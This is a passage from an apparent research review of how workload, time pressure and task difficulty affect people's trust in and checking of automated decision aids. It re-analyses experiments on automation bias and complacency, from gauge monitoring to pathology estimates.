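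A narrower version of the explanation predicts a fall in trust. Someone who checks the gauges too briefly may miss the faulty one, mistake a true alarm for a false one, and trust the system less even though it was right. Under load, errors on true alarms rose from 6% to 9% in the priority experiment and, on weaker evidence, from 19% to 26% in the risk experiment, while errors on false alarms did not rise. However, the tracking-first group made more errors on true alarms than the relaxed group (11% against 3%), and it was the group whose trust did not change.

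Blame could also explain the lower trust under high load. In the memory experiment, wrong advice reduced trust more when the final answer was also wrong, and people who track badly might likewise hold the warning system partly responsible. Tracking error in the priority experiment nearly doubled under high load. Poor tracking could also lower the questionnaire score directly, because all 13 items mention performing well, such as "The automated aid's advice consistently helps me perform well." A participant who is performing badly might disagree with that without thinking any less of the aid. Sato and colleagues also used a second questionnaire, about whether the system is dependable, reliable or deceptive, which does not mention the participant's performance. It gave no clear evidence for or against an effect of load.

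The tracking results suggest that blame alone does not explain the drop in trust. Under low load, both groups beat their targets. Under high load, the tracking-first group missed its target by a wide margin, while the relaxed group came fairly close. If people blamed the warning system for their own failures, trust should have dropped most in the tracking-first group.

Need for help fits both exceptions better. Participants who faced a repeat session had something to lose if they missed a faulty gauge, and those who put tracking first had to depend more on the warning light to monitor the gauges. Either group might have come to value the system more as tracking got harder, enough to offset whatever lowered trust elsewhere. But this explanation is after the fact, and neither experiment measured how much participants felt they needed the system. The risk experiment also found no clear sign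 that the threat of a repeat session changed how people looked at the gauges or responded to alarms. Daly's busy participants surely needed their aid more than the others did, but they did not rate it any higher.

Part of the pattern could be due to chance. The four groups in the table had only 17 or 19 members each, and each experiment produced several trust scores, with the groups differing most strikingly on performance-based trust. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in the group that faced a repeat session, calculated from the published averages and test statistics, is 0.3 to 6.3 points. For the unthreatened group, the interval runs from a fall of 7.9 points to a rise of 0.9. The fall in trust is better supported than the rise because it recurs across the series, while the rise comes from one group in one experiment.

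Even if the fall in stated trust is reliable, it would be small, at about 3 to 5 points on a scale that spans 55. It might also have little effect on behaviour, because trust ratings did not predict use among the Army aviators Ranes and colleagues studied.

The fall in trust may not generalise far, because the aid was unreliable. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025), a presentation on highly automated air transport, describes the error rates of about 30% in previous experiments as unrealistically high. That error rate is near the balance point in the memory experiment, where a modest change in what people notice can raise or lower trust. With an aid that is right 99% of the time, the same step sizes would steadily increase trust even if a busy person missed half of the aid's successes. Load might then slow the growth of trust without lowering it, and the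 main question about the rare error would be whether the person caught it.

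## How task load changes the acceptance of advice

Busy people can accept more advice without trusting the aid any more, as Daly's warned participants did. How much harm this does depends on whether load shifts their response bias, so that they accept more advice of every kind, or reduces their sensitivity, so that they accept more of the wrong advice in particular. The overall acceptance rate mixes these effects:

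share accepted = r × (share of right advice accepted) + (1 − r) × (share of wrong advice accepted)

Suppose an aid is right 85% of the time, and someone accepts 90% of its right advice and 30% of its wrong advice. Overall, they accept 81%. If load doubles their acceptance of wrong advice to 60% and leaves their acceptance of right advice unchanged, the overall rate rises only to 85.5%. An experimenter who recorded only the overall rate would not see that acceptance of wrong advice had doubled.

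The source of the load matters too. Another task takes attention away from checking the advice. When a case is hard, people have a weaker answer of their own to compare with the advice, and when a deadline is short, they may not have time to finish checking.

### Other tasks at the same time

Ranes and colleagues gave their 17 Army aviators four MATB trials of about five minutes each, with automation available for every task. An aviator could switch the automation on at any time, and a prompt recommended it when performance on a task fell below a set level. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. The aviators also rated their workload several times per trial.

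Aviators' workload ratings averaged 20.78 when they followed a prompt and 15.85 when they did not. A second analysis, suited to data in which one outcome is rare, also found the link (p = 0.036). But the aviators rated their own workload rather than having it assigned, so the link does not show that workload made them follow prompts. Following a prompt adds a little work, which could have raised the ratings. Several things going wrong at once could also have raised both the ratings and the appeal of the automation.

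The load that the experimenters assigned had no detectable effect on use, but they never compared easy trials with hard ones. Every trial included difficulty levels labelled 3, 6 and 9, in the order 3-9-6-9-3 or 9-3-9-6-9. If the five periods were equally long, the average levels were 6 and 7.2, and the effect of such a small difference would be hard to detect with 17 people.

Neither trust nor the reliability setting predicted the aviators' use of the automation. The experimenters lowered its reliability by changing how quickly it responded and how closely it kept to its targets. Five minutes may be too short to notice those changes, so the result does not show that the aviators ignored how good the automation was.

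The aviators' unprompted choices varied much more by task. They switched on the automation for resource management in 59 of 68 trials and for tracking in 51, but for communications in only 25 and for system monitoring in 24. Resource management and tracking need continual adjustment, so the aviators may have handed over the tasks that needed the most manual work. Scores were about one point higher for each additional 10% of the time the automation was on, but workload ratings were no lower. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation after switching it on.

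This experiment measures how often people accept help. It cannot show how well they tell right advice from wrong, because a prompt to switch on automation cannot be false in the way a diagnosis can.

In *Effects of Secondary Task Modality and Processing Code on Automation Trust*, Phillips and Madhavan assigned the extra task themselves and used an aid that gave diagnoses. Their 81 students searched X-ray images of luggage for knives. Each image appeared for three seconds. The aid then reported whether there was a knife, and the student decided whether to stop the bag. One bag in five held a knife, and the aid was right 70% of the time. Every student screened 200 bags with an extra task and 200 without one.

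The distraction was one of four counting tasks. Students either listened to songs and counted a word or a sound, or read text beside the X-ray image and counted a word or a symbol. Phillips and Madhavan were testing a theory that tasks interfere more when they use the same sense or the same kind of processing. If so, reading text should interfere with searching for knives, and counting words should interfere with reading the aid's messages.

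| What students counted | Agreed with "knife", undistracted | Agreed with "knife", distracted | Agreed with "no knife", undistracted | Agreed with "no knife", distracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word in songs | 74.0% | 70.3% | 70.2% | 66.8% |
| A sound in songs | 64.6% | 71.7% | 69.6% | 70.2% |
| A word in text | 57.8% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 67.8% |
| A symbol in text | 65.9% | 68.2% | 68.9% | 68.6% |

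Distraction raised agreement with "knife" messages in three groups and lowered it in the fourth. Agreement with "no knife" messages barely changed, except in the group that counted words in songs. The tests of whether the effect depended on the type of distraction gave p = 0.054 for "knife" messages and p = 0.062 for "no knife" messages. Both values are just above the usual 0.05 threshold, although Phillips and Madhavan call the first result significant.

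They suggest that some distractions interfere with the search without reducing complacency, while others are demanding enough to keep people alert to the aid's errors. Chance could also explain the results. All four groups did the same job when undistracted, so there is no obvious reason for one to agree with 74.0% of "knife" messages and another with 57.8%. Agreement then fell in the group that started highest and rose by seven points in the group that started lowest. Scores that are extreme by luck tend to be closer to the average when measured again. Trust ratings show the same pattern, falling in the two groups that started highest and rising in the two that started lowest.

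Phillips and Madhavan do not report how often students agreed with right and wrong messages separately, but the design allows an estimate of how often each type of message was right. If the aid was equally accurate for bags with and without knives, it caught 28 of the 40 knives in each block and raised false alarms on 48 of the 160 harmless bags. That would make 28 of its 76 "knife" messages right (37%), compared with 112 of its 124 "no knife" messages (90%). Students agreed with each type about two-thirds of the time. Caution might explain this, since stopping a harmless bag does less harm than letting a knife through. Still, agreeing with more "knife" messages under distraction would mostly have meant stopping more harmless bags, unless distracted students somehow got better at spotting the true alarms.

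The convoy experiment provides even weaker evidence. Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (*In Automation We Trust*) asked 126 students to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. A map served as the automated tool and favoured the route with the fewest past bombings and the least enemy territory beside it. An intelligence officer on video recommended a different route. Each student made one choice, then rated the risk, their workload and their trust in each source.

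Students who reported higher workload trusted the map less (standardised coefficient −0.25, p = 0.005). Workload did not significantly predict trust in the officer, which was higher among students who saw more risk. But all the students had the same task, so the differences in workload came mostly from the students themselves. A student who found the map confusing might well report both more effort and less trust. The workload scale also had low internal consistency (0.49, compared with at least 0.87 for the trust questionnaires), probably because it covers physical effort and the task needed only a mouse.

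Pearson and colleagues analysed trust but did not report which routes people chose, so the experiment does not show whether students with higher workload followed the map less.

### Hard cases

An extra task leaves the case unchanged, whereas a harder case makes the person's own answer less certain. This is a good reason to give advice more weight, but the added difficulty also makes wrong advice harder to recognise.

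In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (2024), Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues showed participants 240 photographs blurred by varying amounts of visual noise. Participants had six seconds to choose which of four objects each photograph showed. They then saw the aid's choice and had another six seconds to answer again. The aid was right 80% of the time. For half of the photographs, a heatmap marked the areas that had most influenced the aid. Of the 45 participants, 34 gave enough complete responses for analysis.

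Electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity (EEG) while participants made their first choice. Zhang and colleagues divided the strength of one type of brain wave at the front of the head by the strength of another further back, a ratio that tends to rise with mental effort. An algorithm then sorted each person's decisions into low and high workload, which matched the researchers' own grading for 79% of the easy and hard photographs. The method allows for differences between people, since one person may struggle with a picture that another recognises at once.

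Participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, so Zhang and colleagues could score their responses to right and wrong advice separately:

self-reliance = right answers kept / (right answers kept + wrong advice adopted)

AI reliance = right advice adopted / (right advice adopted + right advice rejected)

At high workload, the odds that participants kept a right answer rather than adopting wrong advice (self-reliance) were about a tenth of those at low workload (odds ratio 0.10, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.21). Their adoption of right advice (AI reliance) showed no clear change (odds ratio 0.79, interval 0.55 to 1.10). If participants had simply become readier to accept advice, they should have adopted more right advice too. The pattern therefore looks like a loss of sensitivity (the ability to tell right advice from wrong) and not just a shift in response bias.

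However, the scoring exaggerates this loss. When a participant's first answer and the advice were both wrong but different, Zhang and colleagues counted a switch to the advice as over-reliance but left out cases in which the participant kept the first answer. Trials with two different wrong answers can therefore lower the score but never raise it, and they are more common on hard photographs.

If people adopt wrong advice with the same probability s however hard the photograph is, and a share a of their first answers is right, the odds in the self-reliance score are a(1 − s)/s. These odds halve if a falls from 0.9 on easy photographs to 0.45 on hard ones, even though people adopt wrong advice just as often. This effect probably does not explain the whole result, because a tenfold drop in the odds would require first answers to be right only a tenth as often, and even someone guessing among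 four options should be right about a quarter of the time.

On low-workload decisions, participants with the aid were more accurate than either the participants or the aid alone. On high-workload decisions, the aid was still right about 80% of the time. Participants alone did much worse than that, and even with its help they did worse than the aid alone. Zhang and colleagues call this over-reliance because participants accepted so much wrong advice. But participants would have been right more often if they had accepted all the advice, so judged by expected accuracy, they also rejected too much good advice. Someone who can hardly make out the picture has little basis for deciding when to overrule the aid.

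The heatmaps had no significant effect at either level of workload. Zhang and colleagues point out that a heatmap can mark a sensible part of the picture even when the aid has misidentified it, so it gives little help in spotting errors. (The paper prints identical statistics for the effect of heatmaps on self-reliance and on AI reliance, so one set is probably a copying error. A separate analysis of accuracy also found no significant effect.)

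Participants had only six seconds per answer. Pilot tests suggested that this was enough, but participants probably spent more of that time on hard photographs than on easy ones, so the deadline could explain part of the effect of difficulty.

### Short deadlines

In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment (*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*), people assigned unmanned vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting an aid's recommendation. They had either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With 12 seconds, they used the aid less accurately and reported a higher workload. Lower accuracy can come from accepting more wrong advice, rejecting more right advice, or both, so this result does not show that people accept more advice when they have less time.

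Tatasciore and Loft also varied transparency, or how much the aid revealed about its reasoning. People used the more transparent aid more accurately, trusted it more and found it more usable. But transparency did not reduce the harm done by the shorter deadline. The additional information helps only if people have time to take it in, and a deadline also limits that time.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) measured how people respond to bad advice under time pressure. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a page of logical rules to each alien's symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a valid but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The aid recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so always following it would score 0.70 on average. One group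 saw the advice at the start, another answered first and could then revise, and a third got a random mix of these two arrangements and no advice.

In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, and half of them had timers on the screen. One timer counted down 60 seconds for each puzzle, but people could take longer.

| Advice | Bad advice followed, no timer | Bad advice followed, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Score, no timer | Score, timer |
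|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 86 | 44 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Before the person's answer | 0.41 | 0.59 | 76 | 41 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| After the person's first answer | 0.36 | 0.44 | 79 | 55 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Random mixture | 0.50 | 0.44 | 76 | 54 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

"Bad advice" here means a recommendation of either an inferior or a wrong medicine. When the advice came first, the timers raised the share of bad advice that people followed from 0.41 to 0.59 (p = 0.008). The share rose less when people had to answer before seeing the advice, and it did not rise in the mixed group. Swaroop and colleagues do not report how often people followed good advice, so the timers may have made people more willing to accept any advice, worse at judging it, or both.

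The hurried participants may still have been using the aid well. With advice first, they took 41 seconds per puzzle instead of 76, and their average score fell by only 0.03. At those speeds, a person would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earn about 22 points with the timers, compared with 16 puzzles and 12 points without them. They would also lose about twice as many points to poor prescriptions. That trade-off is a bad one if each patient must get the right medicine, but it could be a good one in a crowded emergency room.

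In an earlier experiment by the same team, timers did not reliably make people follow bad advice more often. The 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Among those who saw advice first, the share of bad advice followed was 0.51 without timers and 0.56 with them (p = 0.13). People who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it was removed, which made the two kinds of block more alike. Other experiments in which each person works both with and without a deadline may understate the effect of time pressure for the same reason.

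Studies of time pressure disagree partly because they differ in whether people see the advice before or after forming their own answer. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and others in which people answered first, then saw advice and could revise. Cutting the time for the first answer did not consistently raise reliance on the advice, and cutting the time for revision usually lowered it. A deadline makes people more likely to keep the answer they start with, whether it is the advice or their own, because they have less time to find reasons to change it.

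Rejecting advice may also take longer than accepting it. In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf had people learn patterns with advice from two AI partners, one more reliable than the other, who switched every ten rounds. Some participants went through a standard procedure for inducing stress, and some could earn money. Money affected reliance on the more reliable partner more strongly than stress did, but both had little or no effect on reliance on the other partner. Participants took longer to reject advice than to follow it, especially with the more reliable partner, and rejections were slowest among stressed participants who could earn money. McGuire and Bernkopf take this as a sign of more deliberate thought. If rejection needs more thought, a deadline will prevent more rejections than acceptances.

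Accepting more advice under time pressure can help when the aid is very reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a finding by Rice and Keller (2009) that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. People under time pressure tended to follow its advice and did as well as the aid or better. As its title indicates, the later paper presents this benefit as more limited.

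### Deadlines and expert judgement

Most of these experiments used students or online volunteers on unfamiliar tasks, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells, a routine task on which experts often disagree. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images with an aid, a working image-recognition model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

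An estimate can move part of the way towards advice, so acceptance here is a matter of degree. Rosbach and colleagues measured it as

weight on advice = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − advice|)

where "first" is the unaided estimate. Someone who first estimated 40%, saw advice of 20% and settled on 30% gave the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

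This difference is small, and the formula ignores the direction in which an estimate moves. Someone who goes from 40% to 50% after advice of 20% has moved away from the advice but still gets a weight of 0.25. Experts' estimates also vary from one occasion to the next, and probably vary more when they are hurried. No group repeated the estimates without the aid, so nobody knows how much they would have changed anyway. Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression that accounts for direction, in which the coefficient for the advice rose from 0.41 to 0.48. But a hurried first estimate is a less reliable guide to what the expert would conclude on a second look, which could raise the coefficient even if the advice had no more influence.

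To count outright errors, they used the 25% tumour-cell threshold that one type of DNA test requires. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert switched to the aid's side of the threshold. The aid was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38. The wrong switches make up about 7% of the aided estimates, 19 of 280 both with and without the countdown. This rate understates how persuasive bad advice was, because a wrong switch was possible only when the expert had started on the right side and the aid was on the wrong one.

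Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these errors more severe, though not more frequent. After a wrong switch, estimates were on average 27.8 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 points without it. An earlier report of the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), gives the average weight on advice in wrong switches as 0.65 with the countdown and 0.58 without it. But each average comes from only 19 cases. If the cases are treated as independent, the published figures give a 95% interval of roughly −4 to 21 points for the difference in error, so the greater severity could be due to chance.

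Across all images, the aid improved the experts' accuracy. With it, their average error fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 when they were unhurried and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they were hurried. The countdown raised their error less when they had the aid, but this interaction was far from significant (p = 0.46). The experts also gave inaccurate advice less weight than accurate advice, so they could partly tell the two apart. The comparison of average weights does not show whether the countdown weakened that ability.

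Each step up through four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, lowered the weight that experts gave to advice by 0.06, the same difference that the countdown made. Only two participants were in the lowest band. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also gave the advice slightly less weight, which is consistent with advice being less persuasive to people who have a stronger answer of their own.

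People under pressure may also ask for advice more often, whether or not they accept it. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people match missiles to missions and changed the timing requirements near the end. Participants called on the automation significantly more often under time pressure, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly.

People under time pressure may consult an aid but still overrule it when it is right. *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022) found that people in a simulated medical search task searched less when time was short and also when they had an aid. Yet people working with the aid always did worse than the aid alone, and they sometimes trusted the results of their own reduced search over the aid's better advice.

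## Missing the aid's errors while busy

To catch a wrong recommendation, the weapons director has to look at the aircraft positions on her display, notice that they contradict the recommendation, and act on the contradiction. She may send the fighters without looking, or look at the right part of the display without registering that the threat is somewhere else. She may also see the contradiction, decide that the aid is more likely to be right, and send the fighters anyway. All three failures produce the same commission error, so a record of her orders would not distinguish them. When the aid gives no warning of a real threat, she can also make an omission error because she doesn't look at the display or doesn't register what it shows.

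Manzey and colleagues could tell these failures apart because students had to click on a reading in the life-support simulation to see it. The computer logged which readings each student opened and for how long. In the second experiment, the researchers also stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown.

| What the student did | Necessary readings opened | Time on each reading | Recall afterwards |
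|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped part of the check | Some missing | Does not settle the matter | Does not settle the matter |
| Looked without taking it in | All | Same as when the aid is right | Wrong or incomplete |
| Noticed and followed the aid anyway | All | Not established | Correct |

When readings stay in view, researchers have to track eye movements instead of clicks, and eye tracking shows only where the eyes point. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which pilots looked at the flight computer's mode indicator and still made errors about the mode. Most experiments on missed errors record only whether people caught the error, not where they looked or what they recalled.

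### Watching automation that usually works

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes the results of its two experiments, which involved 40 people in total, as the first evidence that complacency harms performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives a detailed account of what appears to be the first experiment, which involved 24 people.

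Participants worked on the MATB, tracking a target and managing fuel by hand while automation monitored four gauges. Each ten-minute block had sixteen faults, in which a gauge's pointer moved off centre. If the automation detected a fault, a red light came on and the gauge returned to normal within four seconds. If it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault cleared by itself.

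For some participants, the automation was equally reliable in every block, catching either 14 of 16 faults (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. Everyone completed twelve blocks over four sessions. The researchers switched the automation off in the last two blocks to simulate a total breakdown.

Detection rates in the two conditions did not differ reliably in the first block. In every later block, people with variable automation caught significantly more of the automation's failures, and after the fourth block they caught more than 80%. The detection rate for people with constant automation stayed low until the automation shut down, then improved but never reached the variable group's. Both groups had detected faults well when they did all three tasks by hand, and their response times did not differ.

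The researchers had predicted this difference from the psychologist Langer's argument that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. Langer lists extreme workloads among the conditions that encourage such fixed views, but this experiment varied only the automation.

The evidence on load comes from the 1993 article. When people only had to watch the gauges, they caught the automation's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. They also did well when they had all three tasks and no automation. The misses therefore seem to have depended on having both the automation and the other tasks.

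A change in instructions weakens the comparison with manual work, however. During practice, the researchers asked people to attend equally to all three tasks. Once the automation took over the gauges, they told people to focus on tracking and fuel while still supervising the automation. People who looked at the gauges less were partly following instructions. The change cannot explain the difference between constant and variable automation, since both groups had the same instructions.

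In another experiment in the 1992 report, people supervised one automated task while doing two others by hand. They reported half of the small glitches in automated tracking, 40% of those in automated gauge monitoring and a quarter of those in automated fuel management. They reported glitches after finishing a block, so any they noticed but forgot counted as missed.

### How often people should have looked

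Researchers can call these misses complacency only if they have a standard for how often people should have looked. Manzey and colleagues call sampling that meets such a standard "eutactic", a term they take from Moray and Inagaki.

The timing of the faults gives an idea of what frequent looking would have cost. Suppose someone glances at the gauges every T seconds, with T at least 10, and recognises any fault that is present. Each fault lasts ten seconds, so

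share of failures caught = 10 / T.

Catching every failure takes 60 glances per ten-minute block, while 30 glances catch half of them. The extra 30 glances would catch, on average, one more failure with the more reliable automation, which failed twice per block, and three or four more with the less reliable automation, which failed seven times. Someone busy with tracking might reasonably decide that catching one more failure is not worth 30 more interruptions.

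The low detection rate under constant automation could therefore be sensible. So could part of the variable group's advantage, because people who have seen the aid's reliability change have a reason to keep checking it.

Other results are harder to reconcile with sensible sampling. People with the less reliable constant automation had more to gain from each glance, yet the share of failures they caught did not differ significantly from that of people with the more reliable version. The variable group also caught more failures without doing measurably worse at tracking or fuel management, which suggests that the constant group could have looked more often with little harm to their other tasks. But both points rest on null results from a small experiment. If the groups were equal in size, only six people worked at each constant level, and those with the more reliable automation had just two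 failures to catch per block.

### The same events with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without an automated aid. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students tracked a target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always accurate.

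Each student met 100 events over eight simulated flights. The aid missed six of them and gave wrong instructions on another six.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 correct | 71.85 correct |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.56 noticed | 5.82 noticed |
| 6 with wrong instructions from the aid | 3.92 commission errors | Does not apply |
| All 100 | 88.67 correct | 83.68 correct |

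Students with the aid missed about 40% of the events that it failed to announce, compared with 3% among students without it. They followed nearly two-thirds of its wrong instructions, and 23% of these students followed all six. The students with the aid still did better over all 100 events. At these rates, the aid would have had to fail on about one event in five to stop helping. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the gap in missed events as a cause for alarm about cockpit design, and the abstract of the 1999 article describes the unaided students as outperforming the others.

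The gap in missed events may also be larger than it would be elsewhere. For students working without the aid, nothing marked the six events it missed as different from the rest, yet they responded to 97% of those six and got only 82% of the 88 ordinary events right. Some of this difference arose because any response to the six events, even a wrong one, counted as noticing. The six also included a smaller share of single-gauge faults, which may have been the hardest to spot.

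Students missed the aid's errors even though they did not think it was nearly perfect. It announced 94% of events, but they estimated afterwards that it had announced 81%. They also underestimated how often its instructions were right. They may have thought better of it earlier in the session, but people can evidently miss an aid's errors without overestimating it.

The experiment varied only whether students had the aid. All the students had the same tasks, and checking the aid took the same work for everyone who had it. The results therefore do not show that people check less when they are busier or when checking takes more work. The researchers also did not record where students looked, so a student who followed a wrong instruction may have ignored the gauge, misread it or overruled it.

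### Opening the readings and still missing the error

The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues directly measured how much students checked an aid's diagnoses, and varied how much work the checking took. Of the 56 students, 14 diagnosed faults by hand and 42 had one of three aids. One aid named the fault, another also listed the repair steps, and the most automated one carried out those steps once the student confirmed its diagnosis. The researchers warned students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses followed by a wrong one.

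Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

Most of the checking before this had looked thorough. On average, students opened 93.5% of the readings they needed to confirm each diagnosis. Over time, they cut back only on readings that were useful but not necessary, which saved work without weakening the check. Many checks could still have been incomplete, however. For example, if a diagnosis needs three readings and a student skips each one independently with a probability of 6.5%, the student completes only 0.935³, or about 82%, of the checks.

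Checks that took more work were less complete. Students carried out 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, 93.1% for faults of medium complexity and 91.1% for the most complex, which also required them to intervene in the system and watch what happened. Much of the last decline came from students with the most automated aid, who usually opened the readings but tended to leave out the interventions. This experiment does provide evidence that people check less when checking is more demanding, although the drop was modest.

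A desire to save mental effort, which could explain such shortcuts, did not significantly predict how much people used or monitored an automatic screener in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring* (Drzakowski, 2005). The study measured this desire by questionnaire in 253 students, who searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives in a simulated airport screening task and could use the screener to help. However, a general desire to save effort is different from being overloaded, and someone without that desire may still skip a check when three things need attention at once.

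Trust increased both use and monitoring in Drzakowski's study. If people neglect to check what they trust, more trust should mean less monitoring. One possible reason is that she used disagreements with the screener to measure monitoring. People have to use the screener before they can disagree with it, so those who trusted it and used it more had more chances to disagree.

Incomplete checks explain fewer than half of the errors in the life-support simulation. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 7 had left out part of the check, but 11 had opened every reading needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who followed the aid did not, which suggests that they noticed nothing odd. The two groups had not differed in time per reading during the earlier, correct diagnoses.

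Manzey and colleagues infer that many of these students looked without taking in what they saw. The timing supports this only indirectly. People may slow down because they have noticed a contradiction, so the extra time does not show that looking longer would have helped the others notice it. The comparison also averages across all 18 students who followed the aid, including the 7 whose checks were incomplete.

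The aid's level of automation made no clear difference to these errors. Six of the 14 students followed the wrong diagnosis with the simplest aid, seven with the intermediate one and five with the most automated one. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a substantial effect. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on a simulated aircraft. When the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than without one, mainly because they followed it despite what they could feel in the aircraft's behaviour. The harm was greater when the aid recommended a response as well as identifying the type of icing.

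### After the aid has failed once

The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues tested whether seeing the aid fail would protect people from its next failure, and used the recall questions to find out what had gone wrong. All 88 students used the most automated aid. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start. The aid then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

| Right diagnoses before the final failure | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, earlier failure |
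|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed its final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. Manzey and colleagues report this difference as significant (p < 0.03), but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives p = 0.049. Seeing the aid fail therefore plausibly helps, which agrees with an earlier experiment from the same research group, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

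A longer run of right diagnoses did not lead to more errors, although the researchers had expected people to become more careless as the aid kept working. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 6 followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 right diagnoses, compared with 3 after 20. This difference could easily be chance.

Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 6 had not completed the check. The other 5 had opened all the necessary readings, but 4 of them could not correctly report what they had seen. The fifth reported the contradictory readings correctly but had followed the aid anyway and could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only 4 had gaps in their recall.

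Three of the four students with faulty recall said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's wrong diagnosis implied, when it was much too low. They may have looked at the reading without taking it in and filled the gap with what they expected, or misread it at the time because the diagnosis led them to expect a normal flow. The recall test cannot separate these explanations, but in both cases the students did not knowingly reject the evidence. In this experiment, people rarely overruled contrary evidence that they had clearly seen.

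After an early failure, students' trust in the aid recovered, but they continued to check it more. Trust ratings dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to their starting level. Checking stayed high throughout, with students who had seen the early failure opening 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% among those who had not. The later trust ratings alone would not have revealed this lasting change in behaviour. The researchers had told all the students that the aid could fail, so experiencing a failure had an effect beyond that of the warning.

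The kind of error an aid makes also affects how people rely on it. Yamani describes an experiment with a planning task in which the aid was right either every time or 70% of the time, and its errors were mainly false alarms, mainly misses or a mixture. False alarms made people less willing to act on the aid's signals, while misses had a stronger effect than false alarms on their willingness to rely on it when it gave no signal. Trust fell by a similar amount whichever kind of error the aid made.

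Neither experiment by Manzey and colleagues varied how busy the students were. Everyone had the same two side tasks while dealing with faults, so it is unknown whether a heavier load would mainly make people skip readings or mainly make them take in less of what they open. In the cockpit experiments of Sato and colleagues, people looked at the gauges a little less under load, but they may also have taken in less with each look.

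### Aids that hardly ever fail

The automation in the 1992 experiment failed at least twice every ten minutes, far more often than operators would tolerate in most real systems. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could also limit operators' performance when automation that had been 99% to 100% reliable broke down completely, but they did not test this. At the same rate of faults, automation that caught 99% of them would miss only about one an hour.

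Experimenters can get around this by staging one failure and recording who notices it. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and also tested whether they would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. But each person supplies only one yes-or-no result. If load raised the share of people who missed the failure from 20% to 40%, an experiment would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

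Yamani's presentation outlines a different approach for automated air transport. Participants enter data while monitoring highly reliable automation, and the researchers measure changes in their workload and readiness to intervene. This could reveal a decline in readiness before anything fails, although a participant who is ready to intervene may still not notice the need to. Laboratory sessions also last only hours. Manzey and colleagues point out that operators form their habits over months and years, and say they don't know how far their own results would hold over that time.

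## When reliance is too high or too low

Whether reliance is too high or too low depends on what the alternatives would have produced on average, at the load the person faced.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) uses simpler labels, in which accepting incorrect advice is misuse and rejecting correct advice is disuse. By this definition, a weapons director who accepts 100 recommendations from an aid that is 85% reliable misuses it about 15 times, even if accepting them all was her best option.

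### When checking is impossible

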